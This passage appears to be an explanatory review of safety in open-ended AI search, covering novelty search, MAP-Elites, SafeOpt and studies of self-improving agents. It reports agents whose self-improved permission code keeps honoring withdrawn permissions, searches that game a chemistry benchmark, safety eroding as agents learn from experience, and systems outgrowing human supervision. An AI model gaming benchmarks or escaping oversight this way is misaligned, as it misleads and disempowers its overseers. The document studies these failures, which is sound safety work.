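ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k.

In one experiment, the candidates were small neural networks that steered a robot through a maze, and the distance was the squared gap between two robots' final positions. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 units from its two nearest neighbors scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5. One that stops 10 and 12 units away scores 122, even if it is farther from the exit.

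The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the exit. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for a search that rewarded closeness to the exit and 4 for random selection.

However, this success depended on the maze's outer walls, which limited where the robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of these walls, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space, without learning to navigate. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

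### A definition with an observer

Novelty alone is a poor definition of open-endedness, since a random number generator would meet it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines it through an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting result T after seeing the results up to t. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

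- *Novelty:* for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability:* for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E stands for the average over random variation. Results eventually become harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, but any given result becomes easier to predict as the observer studies more of the results before it. For example, an observer who stops after 10 results might have an error of 2 on result 20 and 5 on result 40, while one who studies the first 30 might have an error of only 3 on result 40.

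A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns all it can about the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, what it shows is novel but not learnable, since past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could never learn from the designs. A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month.

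Under this definition, a system can be both constrained and open-ended. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, always played within the rules of Go, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised and taught experts. Many recent systems are open in some respects and fixed in others. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps weaker agents as stepping stones to better ones but scores every agent on fixed coding tasks.

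### Three levels of incentive

The designer of an open-ended search has only indirect control over the results. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain this by separating three levels:

1. The *ideal objective* is what the designer really wants, including that nothing gets hurt.
2. The *explicit incentives* are what the search algorithm rewards.
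3. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn and act for themselves.

In an ordinary search, designers can usually translate their goal directly into an explicit incentive. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. But in an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good.

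Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, treating it as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction. Humans have incentives of their own, such as hunger, which helped our ancestors survive but now contributes to obesity. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including art and justice, came from humans pursuing more than reproduction. Most safety research treats gaps like these between levels as faults to correct, but a designer who closed every gap might also prevent the best results.

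They call this a tension between creativity and control, and compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study and publish anything, and may spread new weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists may study and share, and may never develop the technology.

The evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, so people can sometimes steer what evolution has made. But cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for.

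### A test that nobody seems to have run

Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how well a search can avoid finding what it should not. It uses *MAP-Elites*, which sorts candidates into a grid of niches by their behavior. As *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020) explains, each niche holds the best candidate found so far. The algorithm picks one of these, changes it slightly, evaluates the result and works out which niche it belongs to. The new candidate takes that niche if it is empty or if the current occupant performs worse.

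In the proposed test, the search must find excellent candidates for the wanted niches without ever discovering a high-scoring candidate for a forbidden one. A simpler version uses novelty search, which must find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall.

Both versions are hard for the same reason. MAP-Elites determines a candidate's niche from its behavior, so it can identify a forbidden candidate only after trying it. Avoiding the trial would require some way to predict behavior. Forbidden niches may also contain stepping stones to good candidates elsewhere. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced MAP-Elites, suggests that changing a candidate from one niche may produce a good candidate for a distant one.

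Nobody appears to have published a result on either version. The closest experiment is in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022), where a robot had to learn many ways of moving while staying inside a safe circle on flat ground. Two standard methods chose movements at random and took the robot deep into the dangerous area. The new method chose movements based on the robot's position and had a recovery routine for returning to the circle. Over ten runs, the robot only rarely took a single step outside the circle and never went more than 50 centimeters beyond it.

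That is a good result, but the proposed test allows no steps outside the safe bounds. Dangerous places were also easy to identify because danger depended only on the robot's position. For language-model agents, the evidence is only weak. For example, *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (Liu, 2026) reports a 20-run simulated pilot in which a checker stopped every unsafe action before it ran.

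### Approved once, unsafe later

A designer might instead test the system thoroughly, approve it and let it run. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this does not work for open-ended agents. They define the estimated risk of a future result A as

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

where h(A) is the harm it would do and Mₜ is what the observer knows at time t. A result is acceptable if its estimated risk is at most ε. Approval fails to carry over when one result is acceptable but a later one exceeds ε.

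This describes a possible failure but doesn't show that it will happen. A system can keep surprising people without becoming more dangerous, as AlphaGo did. The formula also uses the same knowledge Mₜ for both results, so it leaves out a more worrying case, in which the observer underestimates the risk of the later result. Still, testing today's results provides little evidence about results of a kind that nobody has seen.

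An old result can also become unsafe when conditions change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* by having language models repeatedly improve small programs that check permissions. One natural improvement is to store an earlier permission instead of looking it up each time. The program then needs less computation and still passes every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone further up the chain withdraw a permission, and some of the improved programs kept using permissions that had been withdrawn.

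In 22 of 48 histories using parts of existing evolutionary systems, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program even though the archive already contained a correct one. When the researchers rescored the programs under the new rule, all 48 histories ended with a program that was correct on the main tests, though separate tests still found unsafe behavior in three.

A related experiment with 72 histories varied which programs had to pass the new tests. The last two columns each cover 432 programs selected after the change.

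| Program that had to pass the new tests | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Unsafe programs chosen to run | Unsafe programs chosen as a basis for edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 132 | 47 |
| Only the one being edited | 22 | 132 | 0 |
| Only the one that runs | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is encouraging for open-ended search. The models kept editing unsafe programs, which could still serve as stepping stones, but none of those programs ran. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), about research on chip-design algorithms, recommends a similar approach for a different purpose: "Constrain the endpoint, not the route". For safety, this approach works only if testing a candidate does no damage. Zhang and colleagues could test unsafe programs freely because the permissions were simulated.

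A search also needs a rule for what to do when every candidate is unsafe. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements were unsafe. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while reverting to the original program made all 14 safe.

These models were improving efficiency rather than searching for novelty, so the study tests only part of the argument. Other evidence suggests that safety can decline while an agent learns, even if nobody changes the rules. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), attacks on agents succeeded more often soon after they began learning from their own experience, and no model returned to its original level of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers some untested explanations, including shallow safety training and agents' overreliance on their own past experience.

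### Do speed, novelty and safety have to compete?

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety in an open-ended system necessarily makes the third worse. They argue for this but do not measure it. Their example is the public registry of add-on skills for OpenClaw, the agent software in the email incident. Within 60 days the software had over 300,000 users and the registry had more than 5,400 skills, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. But there is no slower registry to compare it with, and the number of skills does not show how novel they are.

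The claim cannot be true of every system. Suppose an agent takes one minute to write an idea and nine to test it, and half of its ideas are both unsafe and useless. It tests six ideas an hour, of which three are useful. Now add a one-minute check that rejects the unsafe half before testing. The average idea then takes 6.5 minutes, so the agent handles about nine an hour, of which more than four are useful. The search is faster and safer, and it loses no useful novel ideas.

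A weaker version is more plausible, namely that once a system has no waste left to remove, it can gain more of one quality only by losing some of another. That is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show how close real systems are to that point.

Experiments with other kinds of limits give mixed results:

- Limits can speed up a search. In *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023), virtual creatures adapted to varied terrain. A grid with fixed, hand-made dimensions explored many environments faster than one that could keep growing, and both led to creatures that could cross diverse terrain.
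- Limits can reduce the gain. *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) had agents improve a formula that chemists use to model electrons. The best formula that met three of four physical constraints reduced the error by about 9%, and one that met all four reduced it by about 6%. Without the constraints, though, the search reliably found formulas that gamed the benchmark.
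- A demand for novelty need not make results worse. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an agent looked for ways to make models less sycophantic and less inclined to seek power. When a judge rejected unsurprising proposals, the best method was more novel. It also scored higher on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking.

The last result partly fits the claim, because every rejected proposal used up one of the agent's iterations. The comparison counts only the proposals the agent scored, so it leaves out this loss of speed. Its safety score also measures the safety of the models the agent trained, not of the agent's own behavior. Similarly, the safest methods in Zhang and colleagues' core experiment produced fully correct programs that were over 43% cheaper to run, but that figure excludes the cost of testing them.

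None of these studies measured all three qualities in one system. A proper test would run the same search under progressively stricter safety limits and record how many results it produced per hour, how novel they were, and how often the agent attempted something harmful.

### Exploring outward from what is safe

Sheth and colleagues suggest several ways to limit an open-ended search. Three of them restrict what the search may try. It could explore only near behavior that people already know is safe. It could have a budget for complexity or novelty, so that each result differs only a little from the last and reviewers can keep up. Or it could follow rules that stay fixed however much else changes.

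A budget for each step slows the search but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go, because many small steps can add up to a large change. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that rules can prevent some kinds of unsafe behavior but not all.

Exploring close to known safe behavior has the strongest theory behind it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, a method that tries to find the highest-scoring setting without ever testing one that scores below a threshold h. It needs at least one setting known to be safe and a number L, the most that the score can change when the setting moves by one unit.

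The method uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown smooth curve. For each setting x, the model gives a best guess μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near settings it has already tested. From these, SafeOpt calculates a likely range for the score, μ(x) ± √β·σ(x), where a larger β makes the range more cautious. It then repeats three steps:

1. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x has a lower bound l(x) high enough that l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two.
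2. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might be the best and those that might help to prove further settings safe.
3. It tests the most uncertain of these and updates the ranges.

Suppose a robot has speed settings from 1 to 20 and falls over if its stability score drops below 2. The score changes by at most 1 from one setting to the next, and the engineers know that setting 3 is safe.

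| Setting tested | Likely range of its score | Settings now in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 5 to 6 | 1 to 8 |
| 8, several times | 2.6 to 2.9 | 1 to 8 |

After the first test, the score at setting 3 is at least 4. A fall from 4 to 2 takes at least two steps, so every setting up to 5 must be safe. The test at 5 extends the safe range by three steps, to setting 8. The search gets stuck there. Even if the true score at 8 is 2.9, setting 9 could score as little as 1.9, so the robot never tries it.

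Setting 9 might in fact score 2.1 and be safe, and setting 15 might score 7, better than anything the robot has tried. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only to get close to the best setting that the search can reach safely. They prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the method does this and never tries an unsafe setting.

The proof depends on L being right. If the score could change by 3 per step, setting 5 could have scored as little as 4 − 6 = −2 when the robot first tried it.

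Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on movie ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries, where a bad electrical stimulation setting can be painful. An ordinary search soon chose options below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt rarely did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the method to the controllers of small flying robots.

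### Why code has no obvious safe distance

SafeOpt needs a way to measure the distance between candidates so that close ones behave similarly. Such a measure exists for speed settings but not for programs. Changing one character can make a program delete files it was supposed to keep, while renaming every variable changes much of the text but not what the program does. Plans in ordinary language have the same problem, since adding "not" can reverse an instruction.

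An engineer could in principle still choose a value for L, but if one edit can turn a harmless program into a disastrous one, that value would have to be enormous. In the robot example, a score of 4 at one setting is enough to show that its neighbor is safe only if L is at most 2. When L is enormous, testing one program can't show that any other is safe, so the safe set never grows.

Comparing what programs do would make more sense than comparing their text, but it usually requires running them. A measure that works well for novelty may also miss behavior that matters for safety. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, two robots that stop in the same place count as identical, even if one of them hit a wall on the way.

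SafeOpt also uses one score for both quality and safety, but a program can do its job very well and still leak a password. The score has to fall gradually as danger approaches, and an agent can delete a database without any such decline beforehand. Even for numerical settings, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* notes that most such methods work only with a limited list of candidates and depend heavily on an extra parameter for how smoothly the score changes.

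Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge how novel and how risky a candidate is. This may be useful, but nobody has a proof like Sui and colleagues' for such a judge. Its mistakes may also be most common on unfamiliar candidates, which open-ended search is meant to produce.

Code, unlike a walking robot or a patient, can be run in a sandbox. If nothing in the sandbox can do lasting damage, the search can try unsafe programs and discard them. But a sandbox doesn't help when the discovery itself is dangerous, as in Sheth and colleagues' example of a system that finds out how to make a harmful biological agent. Deleting the program afterwards would not help if someone had already read the result.

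### Objections to limiting the search

Some researchers see open-ended search as a source of safety. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) points out that a varied collection of solutions gives a system alternatives when it meets a new situation. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses novelty search to look for many different faults in trained agents. Sheth and colleagues accept these benefits but argue that open-ended search can produce failures that are harder to predict.

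Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports both sides. The archives contained correct programs when the rules changed, so keeping a variety of candidates made recovery possible. But the system kept choosing unsafe programs until the researchers refreshed the scores.

Others doubt that limits can work at all. Ecoffet and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, because small changes early in an open-ended search can have large, unpredictable effects later. This is a stronger objection to predicting the results than to limiting what they can do. AlphaGo's strategies were unpredictable, but they could only affect a game of Go. An agent with access to email or a laboratory has no such built-in limit, so people have to impose one.

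A related worry is that limits will remove what makes the search worthwhile. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict creativity in general, and that art and games can have much looser limits than medicine or robotics. The maze experiment is also evidence against this worry, because novelty search did far better with walls than without them. But those walls kept the robots in the area that contained the exit, and a badly placed safety limit could just as easily exclude useful solutions.

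Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that an open-ended system is useful only if people can follow it. By their definition, a system whose results become too complex for anyone to learn from is no longer open-ended for human observers, and people can no longer supervise it. They don't claim to know how to keep such a system understandable. *OMNI* (2023), which guides a search with a model of what people find interesting, suggests updating that model with feedback from people or other AI systems, but leaves safe use an open question. The definition from Hughes and colleagues does suggest a practical warning sign. If studying more of a system's results no longer helps reviewers predict the next ones, they have stopped learning from it, and the operator has a good reason to pause the search.
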